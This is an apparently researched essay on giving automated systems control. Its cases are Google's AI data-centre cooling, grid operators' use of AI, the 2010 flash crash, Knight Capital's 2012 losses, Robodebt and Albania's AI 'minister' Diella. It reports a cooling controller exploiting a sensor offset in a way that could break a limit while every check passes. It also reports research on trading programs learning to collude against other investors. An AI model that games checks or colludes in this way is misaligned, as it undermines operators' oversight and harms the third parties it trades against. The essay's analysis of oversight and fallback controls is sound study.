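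Servers turn almost all their electricity into heat, which pumps, chillers and cooling towers must remove. These machines affect one another, and the best combination of settings changes with the weather, so engineers cannot write a good rule for every situation. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes how DeepMind instead trained neural networks on records from thousands of sensors. One group of networks predicted the site's power usage effectiveness (PUE), the building's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. Two more groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the system would not recommend settings that took the site outside its limits.

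The team tested this at a working data centre by turning the recommendations on and later off. With them on, the site used 40% less energy for cooling, which cut its overhead (all the energy that does not go into the computers) by 15%. If the computers draw 10,000 kilowatts and everything else draws 1,200, a 15% cut in overhead saves 180 kilowatts, or 1.6% of the building's total. That is still a lot of electricity for a company with many such buildings.

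The operators then asked for more automation, giving up their role of approving the recommendations because of the workload. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators had learned some better practices from the recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines. But carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and the operators wanted to know if they could get similar savings without the manual work. The later system chooses new settings every five minutes, so doing the work by hand would mean checking and entering 288 sets a day.

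### One cycle, every five minutes

Under direct control, each cycle goes as follows:

1. The AI system, which runs in the cloud, collects the latest readings from the data centre's sensors.
2. Its neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature.
3. It discards any combination that would break the safety limits the operators have defined, and any that it is not confident about.
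4. It picks the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use and sends it to the data centre.
5. The local control system checks these settings against its own set of limits, and only then applies them.

Operators can exit AI mode at any time. Control of the cooling then passes to on-site rules, the kind of ordinary automation most of the industry used. Control also passes to these rules automatically if the AI system breaks a safety limit. The software makes the switch gradually to avoid jolting the equipment.

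Gamble and Gao reported energy savings of 12% when direct control began and about 30% nine months later. These figures are not comparable with the 40% from 2016. The earlier test switched the system on and off at one site, while the later figures average several data centres and compare the energy used per unit of cooling with past performance. Google had kept the AI system within narrower limits than the equipment allowed, giving up some savings for safety, and planned to widen those limits as the technology matured.

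The 2018 system is an AI agent, but the actions it can take are more like a thermostat's than those of the office agent with a payment card. It can make the water colder or run another pump, but it cannot write to anyone or sign anything.

### The trial in two other buildings

Google's announcement left out most of the technical detail, but some of it can be inferred from a later trial that used a similar core algorithm. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes this trial, in which DeepMind and Google worked with Trane, a supplier of building controls, at a university and at a commercial building with shops, flats and a clinic. The AI system controlled up to 12 settings, including the chillers' temperatures and the number of pumps running, and chose from about 100,000 combinations for each decision.

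Ten networks made every prediction, and the system treated disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. It kept a combination only if

predicted reading + spread of the predictions ≤ limit

and usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a similar penalty for uncertainty. With a limit of 45°F for the water, a prediction of 44.5°F with a spread of 0.3 passes, but the same prediction with a spread of 0.8 fails. In one decision out of 20, the system instead tried something promising that it was less sure of, so as to learn from the result. That comes to about 14 small experiments a day on a building in use.

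The trial ran for three months at each site. The AI system and the existing rule-based controller took alternate days, and the team ignored the first two hours after each switch. They compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and similar demand for cooling. The AI system used about 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the commercial building. The trial provides better evidence than a comparison with past performance, and it probably understates the benefit for a typical building, because engineers had tuned the existing rules beforehand. The savings were smaller in hot weather and under heavy load, when the equipment runs near full capacity and the controller has few options.

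Past data was poor for training the networks because the old rules had nearly always used the same settings. The networks learned to predict energy use from the weather and the load, and ignored the settings. The team eventually trained them only on data from days when the AI system was in control, although the rules had produced about ten times as much. This supports Branwen's argument that acting helps a system learn.

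The limits were also hard to write. The building managers could judge whether a given situation was acceptable, but nobody had ever asked them to list everything that was unacceptable. The team ended up with 59 limits on the settings and 24 on the resulting sensor readings. Sometimes these limits contradicted one another and left no permitted action. At other times the team noticed that the old rules led to actions they had forbidden the AI system to take, so they relaxed the limits. The system could always obey the limits on settings, but how well it obeyed the limits on readings depended on how well it could predict those readings.

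How well a limit on a reading works also depends on the sensor's accuracy. The 45°F limit applied to the main thermometer, and at one point the chillers' own thermometers read 2°F higher than that one. The AI system learned to set the chillers to 47°F, which brought the main reading to exactly 45°F. Luo and colleagues rightly count this as an improvement, because the main thermometer was the one to trust. If the main thermometer had been reading 2°F too low, the same behaviour would have made the water too warm while every check showed that the limit held.

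### What others have installed since

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classes the Trane work as two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. Other companies have since made serious use of similar methods. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Zhan and colleagues in which learned control saved 14–21% of energy in a production data centre. It also cites 2018 work by Lazic and colleagues, who criticised Google's 40% figure as hard to reproduce and documented a 17.9% cut in cooling costs at Google's data centres with a more conventional planning method. It therefore seems safer to expect savings of 10% to 20% than 40%.

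It is harder to establish how widely companies now let AI run their cooling. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that evidence from real installations has not kept up with the algorithms. Google gives its average PUE for 2025 as 1.09, meaning nine units of energy go to overhead for every 100 that reach the computers, but this figure reflects everything the company does to save energy, not just its use of AI.

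### Electricity grids

A mistake in a data centre's cooling mostly harms its owner. A mistake on a power grid can black out a region, and grid operators have been slower to give AI anything to control. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) manages about 90% of the state's electric load. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) sets out what it was using AI for in August 2025 and what it was considering:

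| Job | How ERCOT does it | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting battery charge and the demand of large flexible customers | AI models, up to a week ahead | In use |
| Finding errors in market prices | Staff with rule-based software | New tool in development |
| Studying power flows and network limits in real time | Conventional software, which is slow | Possible use, to allow more studies |
| Responding to emergencies | Operators | Possible use, as an adviser |

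Even so, much of the grid is automatic. Conventional software calculates roughly every five minutes how much each power station should generate, and protective relays disconnect a faulty line in a fraction of a second. People in the control room supervise this and make the decisions that have no fixed rule, such as when to order load shedding (cutting off some customers to save the rest of the grid). Relays also shed load automatically if the grid's frequency falls too far. ERCOT suggests that a language model could one day recommend such steps to operators, but warns that these models are not reliable enough for critical uses without expert oversight.

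ERCOT's reasons for going slowly are mostly practical. Its data are incomplete and scattered, security standards limit its use of cloud computing, and engineers hesitate to trust recommendations that nobody can explain. PJM (2024), which runs the grid for 67 million people in the eastern United States, likewise concluded from its own trials that AI's potential is enormous but will take time to realise. Its collaboration with Google, described in *AI's Potential for the Planet (and Beyond)* (Vahdat, Gomes and colleagues, 2026), is planning work that aims to speed up connections to the grid. None of this is a rule that AI must only advise, and ERCOT also writes that "AI-driven automation" could improve real-time control. It lists controlling the grid's frequency and restoring power after a blackout among the possible uses across the industry.

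The more immediate problem is that data centres can change their demand faster than grid operators can respond. NERC (2026), which sets reliability standards for most of North America, has analysed numerous events since 2022 in which computing loads disconnected unexpectedly, none of which planning studies had predicted. NERC published a guideline on such loads in May 2026. *NERC Reliability Guideline Signals Expanded Focus on Reliability Effects* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, notes that the guideline is voluntary and describes drops and swings in demand within seconds, which leave operators "little to no room" to react. These changes can happen without any AI choosing them, and even when staff fully control a data centre, the grid operator may have very little control over its effect on the grid.

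### Who controls the cooling

In 2016 the AI system recommended cooling settings, and operators decided whether to apply them. Since 2018 the system has chosen the settings itself. This is a real but narrow transfer of control, because people still decide what the system should minimise and which limits it must respect.

The operators can usually stop the system in time. Two sets of checks come before each action, and the system only predicts up to an hour ahead, for quantities that sensors measure continuously. But the operators may miss a fault that the sensors do not show, as with the thermometers.

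Google can also take back control of cooling, because it owns the equipment and can return to the old rules. Since the AI's objective is narrow, leaving AI mode would only use some extra electricity, and Google can estimate how much in advance. On the grid, ERCOT could drop its AI forecasts and return to older ones, but it could hardly work out by hand, every five minutes, what some 1,250 generating units should produce. It would need another program to replace the one that does this.

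This is partly true of Google as well. When operators leave AI mode, the rules take over, so operators do not need to be able to cool the building by hand. They still need to notice when something is wrong and to keep the rules in working order.

Operators need practice to notice problems, and automation removes much of it. An operator who entered each recommendation had to look at it and could see what followed, while one who supervises an automatic system may look closely only when an alarm sounds. Operators hired later may never have chosen a setting. The AI system's successes also make faults harder to recognize, because a strange setting could be a new discovery. Gamble and Gao describe the system finding methods that surprised the operators, such as using winter weather to produce unusually cold water. Luo's team dealt with this by regularly comparing the AI system's decisions with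 those of the old rules, which works only as long as somebody understands both. Neither group reports measuring operators' skill, so a decline is reasonable to expect but has not been shown here.

ERCOT has the opposite problem for now. It hires people for their knowledge of power systems and lists their lack of training in machine learning as an obstacle. This partly helps with keeping control, because these people could run the grid without the AI. But they may also be less able to tell when a model's forecast is wrong.

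The rules deteriorate too. Chillers lose capacity as scale and dirt build up, and sensors drift, so rules that nobody has used for three years no longer quite fit the plant. In Luo's trial, the rules ran the plant on alternate days, so the fallback was tested constantly. A company could get much of the same assurance by running on the rules for one day a month, with operators choosing some of the settings themselves. If the AI system saves 30%, this would reduce the average saving to about 29%.

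Wider limits are harder to guard against because people widen them for good reasons. The AI system cannot change its own limits, but its owners can, and a good safety record encourages them to. Because that record comes from operating within the old limits, it is much weaker evidence of how the system will behave beyond them.

Giving one AI system control of cooling, the timing of computing work and dealings with utilities would matter more than giving it control of cooling alone. By early 2026 Google had agreed with utilities to make one gigawatt of its demand flexible, mainly by shifting or reducing computing work when the grid is short of power. A system that managed all of this would need to weigh delaying computing work against a payment from a utility, and Google could no longer tell from an energy meter whether it was doing well. Google could still switch the system off, but that might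 break a contract, so it would have more reasons to delay.

The fallback could also disappear without anyone deciding to remove it. Google had working rules to fall back on in 2018 because its data centres were older than the AI system. A company that designs a new data centre around AI control may see no reason to pay engineers to write and tune a second controller. Its operators could still turn the AI off, but they would have no other controller to replace it.

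## Trading programs: the 2010 flash crash and Knight Capital's losses in 2012

Share prices can collapse in seconds, whereas a data centre warms up slowly enough for its operators to step in. Software has long placed many of the orders in American markets, and even very simple software can do great damage there. The program at the centre of the "flash crash" of 2010 followed a rule that can be stated in one sentence. The program that cost the broker Knight Capital $460 million in 2012 was running code that the firm had stopped using nine years earlier.

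### Nine per cent of the volume

On 6 May 2010, share prices were already falling because of the European debt crisis. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The SEC, which regulates US securities markets, and the CFTC, which regulates futures, investigated the crash that followed. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) carries an edited summary of their report.

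The company used a program that aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the market's trading volume in the previous minute, with no minimum price or time. It sold 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes. In an earlier sale of this size, the company had combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

Tying sales to volume makes sense on an ordinary day because heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers, but that was not true on 6 May. Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very quickly and avoid holding much for long. They built up about 3,300 contracts and soon started selling them. With few other buyers, their programs passed the same contracts back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to what they held. All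 this trading counted as volume, so the selling program sped up.

Some invented numbers show how this feeds on itself. Suppose that everyone else trades 10,000 contracts a minute, and that each contract the program sells changes hands m times within the minute, including the first sale. Then

volume this minute = 10,000 + m × program's sales this minute

program's sales next minute = 0.09 × volume this minute

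| Minute | Sales if m = 1 | Sales if m = 6 | Sales if m = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| 2 | 981 | 1,386 | 1,872 |
| 3 | 988 | 1,648 | 2,922 |
| 4 | 989 | 1,790 | 4,056 |
| Eventually | 989 | 1,957 | No limit |

Sales level off if m is below 1/0.09, or about 11. Above that, they keep growing until the program has nothing left to sell. The number of people who actually want to own the contracts is the same in all three columns.

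In the flash crash itself, the E-mini fell about 3% in the four minutes to 2:45 p.m., and another 1.7% in 15 seconds shortly afterwards. By then, the waiting buy orders were worth $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

The high-frequency programs do not seem to have malfunctioned. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examined the E-mini trades of every account and found that high-frequency traders followed the same pattern during the crash as on the three previous days. Together, they and the market's other short-term traders never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they were unlikely to absorb a sale of 75,000.

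Others have disputed how much the selling program was to blame. Kirilenko and colleagues mention an argument by Nanex, a market data company, that the program only offered contracts and waited for buyers to accept its price. Another study found that this was true of half its orders. The timing also counts against blaming the program alone. It had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45. It sold the remaining 40,000 or so more than twice as fast over the next six minutes, but buyers had come back and prices were rising rapidly. The crash seems to have required both a careless sale and a market with very few buyers.

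### A pause of five seconds

The buyers came back after the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software stopped trading in the E-mini at 2:45:28. The software does this when a chain of orders is about to move a price too far, which for the E-mini meant more than six index points. Traders could still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, but no trades took place. After five seconds the exchange set a new price by auction, as it does at the start of each day. Prices stabilised and soon began to recover.

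The timing suggests that the five-second pause helped stop the fall, though no one can be sure the fall would have continued without it. The pause mainly gave buy orders time to accumulate before more sales could go through. Nobody at the exchange decided to stop trading, and five seconds is hardly long enough for a person to find out what is happening.

In the market for individual shares, pauses made the crash worse. Many of the firms that normally offer to buy and sell had set their systems to stop after a sudden price move, so that staff could check whether their data were wrong and whether some catastrophe had happened that they had not heard about. Some firms resumed trading by hand, but volume had risen almost tenfold and they could keep up with only some of the shares.

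The exchanges stayed open while these firms were absent. Orders to sell at whatever price was available were matched with placeholder bids as low as a penny, which nobody had expected to use. Over 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below those of minutes earlier, and the exchanges cancelled them after the market closed. A firm that stops its own program protects itself but leaves the market with one fewer buyer, whereas an exchange that halts all trading in a share prevents anyone from selling it at such prices during the halt.

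### Knight Capital's eighth server

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces how this program went wrong:

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a feature called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
2. In 2005 programmers moved the part of the code that counted the shares traded so far, which had told Power Peg when an order was complete. Nobody tested Power Peg again.
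3. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the flag, or software switch, that had once activated Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.
4. On 1 August, customer orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server and activated Power Peg. Without a working count, it kept sending orders long after it had bought or sold what the customers wanted.

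Over about 45 minutes, Knight's program turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions.

From about 8 a.m., an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but the firm had not designed these as alerts and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a very large position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. The program sending the orders was not connected to that limit. The monitoring screen did not display the limits or sound an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones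 were coming from.

Knight's staff noticed the problem fairly quickly but took too long to understand it, so they did not meet Wiener's condition for stopping a machine in time. The technicians searched for the fault while the program was still trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

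Knight's staff could have disconnected the program without knowing what was wrong with it. But the firm had no procedure for when to do so, and staff may have hesitated because disconnecting it would also have interrupted customers' genuine orders. An off switch is of little use in a fast market unless someone is allowed to use it before finding the cause.

### Rules for machines that are faster than people

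Regulators and exchanges have several ways to deal with this difference in speed, some of which were in place before the accidents.

| Safeguard | What it does | What it gives people |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker | Stops all trading in a share after a large price move | Time to check the news and their data |
| Price band | Blocks trades too far from recent prices, while other trading continues | Protection from absurd prices, even if nobody is watching |
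| Pre-trade limit | Rejects orders that look wrong or would take a firm past a preset amount | A limit on losses before anyone notices a fault |
| Kill switch | Cuts a program off from the market | A way to stop it before finding the fault |
| Cancellation rule | Reverses trades at clearly mistaken prices | A chance to undo some of the damage |

Market-wide circuit breakers already existed in 2010, but the flash crash did not trigger them. Within five weeks the SEC approved circuit breakers for individual shares in the S&P 500. These stopped trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. The investigators also suggested price bands, which US exchanges introduced in 2013.

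The SEC adopted a rule in November 2010 requiring brokers to set pre-trade limits. The rule already applied to Knight when Power Peg started trading. Knight's compliance department had listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but had not considered what would happen if the order program failed. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the case, the first it had brought under the rule.

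Most of these safeguards do not rely on people reacting quickly, because people set the limits in advance, as Google's operators do for cooling, and software enforces them. A kill switch that a person has to press does rely on a quick reaction, and Knight's losses show why it needs automatic limits alongside it. In 2024 Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, called for both kill switches and automatic limits. According to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*, he also said that managers should answer for any harm their trading algorithms do.

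### Programs that learn to collude

A limit on prices or losses will not catch a program that steadily earns too much money. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) studied whether programs that learn to trade could collude, holding back from competing and so earning more at other investors' expense.

They first worked out in theory when well-informed traders could sustain collusion, then replaced those traders with learning programs in a simulated market. In each round, the programs receive private information about what an asset is worth and choose how much to trade. Other investors trade for unrelated reasons, which adds noise to the price. The programs use a standard method called Q-learning, which keeps a score for every action in every situation and updates it after each round:

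new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + γ × best score in the next situation)

Here α sets how quickly new results replace old ones, and γ sets how heavily future profit counts. The programs never exchange messages, and the formula contains no instruction to cooperate.

A simplified example shows how trading programs can make more money by each buying less. Two programs correctly estimate that a share is worth $12 more than its price, and every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by $1. If both buy 4,000 shares, the price rises by $8 and each makes $4 a share, or $16,000. If both buy only 3,000, each makes $18,000. But if one buys 4,000 while the other buys 3,000, the first makes $20,000 and the other $15,000. Each can therefore profit by buying more, and competition should bring both back to $16,000.

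In the simulations, the programs kept earning more than the competitive profit. Dou and colleagues found two ways this happened. One is a "price-trigger" strategy, in which a program trades cautiously until the price moves more than it should have, then trades heavily for a while. In the example, a program that abandons cautious trading gains $2,000 once, then loses $2,000 in every round in which both buy 4,000, so two such rounds leave it worse off overall. The strategy requires a market with little noise, since otherwise the programs cannot tell from the price who has been trading heavily. It also requires many investors who pay little attention to information about the asset's value.

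The other way, called "over-pruning bias", needs no retaliation. Heavy trading produces larger gains and losses, so a program that tries it may lose a lot through bad luck. The program then lowers its score for heavy trading and rarely tries it again, so the score stays too low. A lucky gain does less harm because the program repeats the action and corrects the score. If all the programs learn this way, they can all settle on cautious trading.

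These results show that collusion can arise without anyone planning it, but they don't show how often this happens. The programs are simple and face the same kind of market repeatedly until their behaviour settles. In a real market, conditions change, high profits attract new competitors, and managers replace programs that seem to be missing opportunities. More advanced models could be better or worse at colluding.

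Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, so it can't happen without agreement or intent. This is a fair objection to the word, and it matters in law because cartel cases usually depend on evidence of an agreement. But investors on the other side of the trades lose the same amount of money whether or not the trading is called collusion.

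### AI agents in markets

In October 2025, Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time (Les Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). A year later, Hall warned that AI trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and make it harder to find buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

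So far this is mostly a warning about the future. A survey by the Bank and another regulator, published in October 2026, found that 46% of responding financial firms used agents that could act within set restrictions, and 22% had agents with "conditional autonomy". Only 2% used agents with broad autonomy, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The figures cover all work, not just trading. Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, said in the speech *Agents of change* that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk jobs such as research, but that this could change quickly.

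Breeden worried most about trading agents responding to the same event in the same way, which might worsen a fall in prices. This could happen even if every agent did what its owner wanted, as the high-frequency programs apparently did in 2010. The Bank is studying this risk in simulated markets where AI agents manage portfolios, and is considering whether markets need something like a kill switch that covers all of them at once.

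Regulators are also considering how much a person should have to approve. According to Reuters' *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026), the Financial Stability Board, an international body, proposed in June 2026 that firms require human approval for high-risk actions, such as transactions above a certain size. This is compatible with Breeden's view that it is unrealistic to rely on a person to approve everything an agent does. But Knight's program caused its losses through millions of small orders, most of which would probably have been below any such threshold, so a limit on the orders' total size would have worked better.

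### Damage, decisions and keeping power

In the flash crash, people decided to sell and chose the rule the program followed, while the program determined how fast to sell. Nobody decided that prices should crash, and no program had that goal. At Knight, the software bought and sold billions of dollars of shares in trades that nobody had chosen. Software can therefore do severe damage to a market even when it has very little power to make decisions. A trading program that learns has more of this power, because it can settle on a strategy that its owner did not choose and may not understand.

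Whether people could stop the programs in time depended mostly on what they had prepared. The exchange had an automatic safeguard that stopped trading in the E-mini within seconds. Knight had people watching, but they took 45 minutes to stop its program.

Taking power back from these programs was easy. Knight could disconnect its program, the mutual fund company could choose a different rule, and regulators could change the requirements for brokers. None of the programs could resist. Returning the whole market to human traders would be much harder, as some firms found when they tried to trade by hand on 6 May.

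The owner of a profitable trading program also wants to keep it running. If several firms' programs learned to collude, the firms would profit from leaving them alone, and regulators would find no messages or agreements to use as evidence. The programs could then keep their influence over prices for years without doing anything to protect it, because their owners would protect it.

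## Government decisions: Australia's Robodebt and Albania's AI minister

A government has less reason to stop a program that wrongly collects money than a trading firm has to stop one that loses money. Between 2015 and 2019, an Australian welfare scheme that became known as Robodebt demanded A$1.73 billion from more than 400,000 people, largely based on one faulty calculation. It did not need AI to do this. Albania's government has called an AI system, Diella, a minister since September 2025, though Diella mostly helps people use a website.

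### Averaging a year's income

In Australia, the benefit a person receives depends on what they earn each fortnight. The tax office's records usually showed only what an employer had paid over a longer period, often a year. Robodebt estimated fortnightly earnings by "income averaging", which divides the year's pay by 26 and assumes the person earned that amount every fortnight. According to ANU Reporter, the scheme based debts on the difference between this average and the income people had reported while receiving payments.

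Suppose someone earns A$26,000 from July to December, or A$2,000 a fortnight, then loses the job and lawfully claims benefit from January to June. Averaging the income over the year gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which the person earned nothing. Assume for simplicity that the full benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100.

| Each fortnight | July to December | January to June |
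|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid | None claimed | A$550 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | None claimed | A$100 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

The result is a debt of 13 × A$450, or A$5,850, for a person who owes nothing.

Another person might earn A$1,000 every fortnight of the year and claim the full benefit from January to June without reporting those earnings. This person really would owe A$5,850. Both people have the same total on their tax records, so even a very intelligent program could not tell them apart from that total alone, and somebody has to check their payslips or bank statements.

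Averaging works only for people with steady earnings. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who analysed the method for the later inquiry, writes on Austaxpolicy that the assumption of steady earnings is unlikely to hold for many people who do not work standard full-time hours. It fits students particularly badly because the academic and tax years do not coincide.

### Recipients had to disprove the debt

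Before Robodebt, a compliance officer who found a mismatch between tax and benefit records would investigate it, and could ask the employer for pay records. This limited the agency to roughly 20,000 cases a year. By late 2016, the new system was starting up to 20,000 a week. It sent letters automatically and left recipients to explain the mismatch. If they did not reply or could not produce payslips, the system could use their average income instead. The agency could then recover the claimed debt from later benefits or a tax refund.

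The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, traced the scheme to a Department of Human Services proposal that became a budget measure in 2015. The scheme pursued debts from as far back as the financial year 2010–11, so some people had to find payslips more than five years old. The law required the government to establish that a debt existed, but the government presumed the debt and left recipients to disprove it.

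The average debt was about A$4,000, based on totals in Mortgage Business. Some recipients may have owed the government money, but averaging could not show whether they did or how much. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the inquiry's finding that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal" and made many people feel like criminals. Witnesses included mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

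### Four years to stop a simple program

Lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging alone was not a lawful basis for a debt. Whiteford publicly warned about the problem in 2017. From that year, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, also ruled against averaging in individual cases. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that the scheme continued despite many such rulings and several inquiries by oversight agencies.

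The tribunal could cancel one person's debt but could not order the agency to change its program. Its first-level decisions were not public, and the department did not appeal against them. An appeal could have led to a ruling that other people could use. So each recipient who won had the decision in their own case overridden, while the program kept producing the same kind of debt for others. The government had also counted the expected savings in its budget, which made the scheme expensive to abandon.

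The Federal Court could settle the legal question more generally. In November 2019, with a test case brought by a recipient named Deanna Amato approaching, the government stopped raising debts from averages alone. It then conceded the case, and the court declared Amato's debt invalid. In 2020, the government promised to refund about A$720 million. A class action added A$112 million in 2021, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million to settle an appeal.

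The program had already stopped almost three years before the Royal Commission began in August 2022. The inquiry established how it had started and why it had lasted. This took 303 hours of hearings, 115 witnesses and over 958,000 government documents, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), which reprints Holmes's preface. Holmes had expected to learn how such an unreliable method became part of a government scheme, and was startled by how many other ways the scheme had failed the public. SBS reported that the inquiry thought a compensation scheme would be too complex and advised raising welfare payments instead.

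### A minister who is not in the cabinet

Diella began as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the website where Albanians request official documents and other services. According to the Albanian Government, it launched in January 2025, and by September it had registered 972,000 interactions and 36,000 documents carried its digital seal. Prime Minister Edi Rama then announced that it would become a minister and clean up public procurement, the buying of goods, services and building work with public money.

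The government's website now calls Diella "Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence", but DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) notes that Diella was missing from the list of 16 cabinet members that the president approved that September. The president's decrees instead made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". Three days after the second decree, the government played a video in parliament in which Diella's avatar, a woman in traditional dress, said that it was "not here to replace people, but to help them", as Fortune (2025) reported.

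Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to annul the relevant parts of the decrees, arguing that they created a ministerial post and powers with no basis in the constitution. The court rejected the request on 8 October 2026. Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026) reports that the grounds were mostly procedural: the provisions did not lay down general rules that the court could review, and the members lacked standing to bring a dispute over the division of powers. ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* reports that the court did not decide whether the appointment was constitutional.

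The court published its full reasons on 9 November. According to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026), the court described Diella as an AI platform for processing procurement data, with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently. The court found that the decrees had not made Diella a member of the cabinet, and that whoever holds a power by law remains responsible for using it, even when an AI system does the work. It also wanted a clear legal framework, human oversight, and a way to suspend the system if someone might have manipulated its data. Two judges dissented and would have struck down the provisions, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026).

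24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026) quotes the court's general rule that using a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a public power. The rule settles who has formal authority, but officials could still sign whatever the system recommends.

In a separate lawsuit, the actor Anila Bisha is seeking €1 million over the use of her face and voice for Diella's avatar. She says she agreed to their use for the website's assistant, but not for a minister. Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026) reports that a Tirana court refused to suspend Diella immediately but allowed the case to proceed.

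### What Diella does, and who runs it

According to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, Rama plans for Diella not only to answer questions but also to draft the terms of tenders, specify who may bid, set price limits and check bidders' documents, with a human expert reviewing its recommendations at each stage. Rama has said that the final decision will stay with the "competent commission", the officials appointed to judge a tender.

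It is less clear how much of this exists. In a speech for the thirtieth anniversary of Albanian public procurement, which the Albanian Government published, Rama said that the transition to AI was well advanced and that much of the workflow no longer involved people. Yet when he presented a new procurement model in November 2026, he said that the government was ready to begin building the electronic system. In the Media and Information Agency's official transcript, *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, he describes most of Diella's procurement work in the future tense. Diella would assemble a file on each business from more than 40 public registers, so that bidders no longer had to collect certificates, and would supervise the drafting of specifications and the evaluation of bids. According to Albeu's *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created*, a second AI system, Gjoni, is also coming.

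More than a year after its appointment, Diella was an assistant with a minister's title, and its larger role was still only planned. An information technology specialist told DW in October 2025 that it was "just a chatbot", and the later speeches give little reason to disagree on the main point, which is whether it decides tenders.

The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) built Diella using technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026). AKSHI also runs much of the state's other digital infrastructure. *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (IntelliNews, 2026) reported in August that prosecutors accuse senior AKSHI officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. Prosecutors had already placed the agency's director and deputy director under house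 arrest, according to Koha.

24 Orë's *OCCRP*, a summary of an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, adds that the authorities had seized more than €40 million in assets. The case shows why bidders might want someone outside the agency to check the system. It isn't evidence that anyone tampered with Diella, because Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders and no court had convicted anyone.

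### The case for automating the work

Rama has a serious argument for using AI. He told the New York Times that technology has no friends, accepts no coffee and does not fear reprisals, whereas Albania is "a country of cousins". An official may favour a cousin's bid without taking any money. A program can apply the same criteria to every bidder and record each step. Albania also carries out thousands of procurements a year, and Rama says many failings come from officials' lack of expertise rather than corruption. A system that spots a missing certificate in seconds would also help honest officials.

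Some of Albania's figures are encouraging, but they mostly predate any AI. Rama says that contracts negotiated directly, without prior notice, fell from 31% of procedures in 2012 to 2.4% last year. In 2025, 23% of Albanian contracts had a single bidder, compared with 32.3% in the European Union. These figures are evidence in favour of older reforms, such as moving tenders online, and can't be used to measure what Diella adds.

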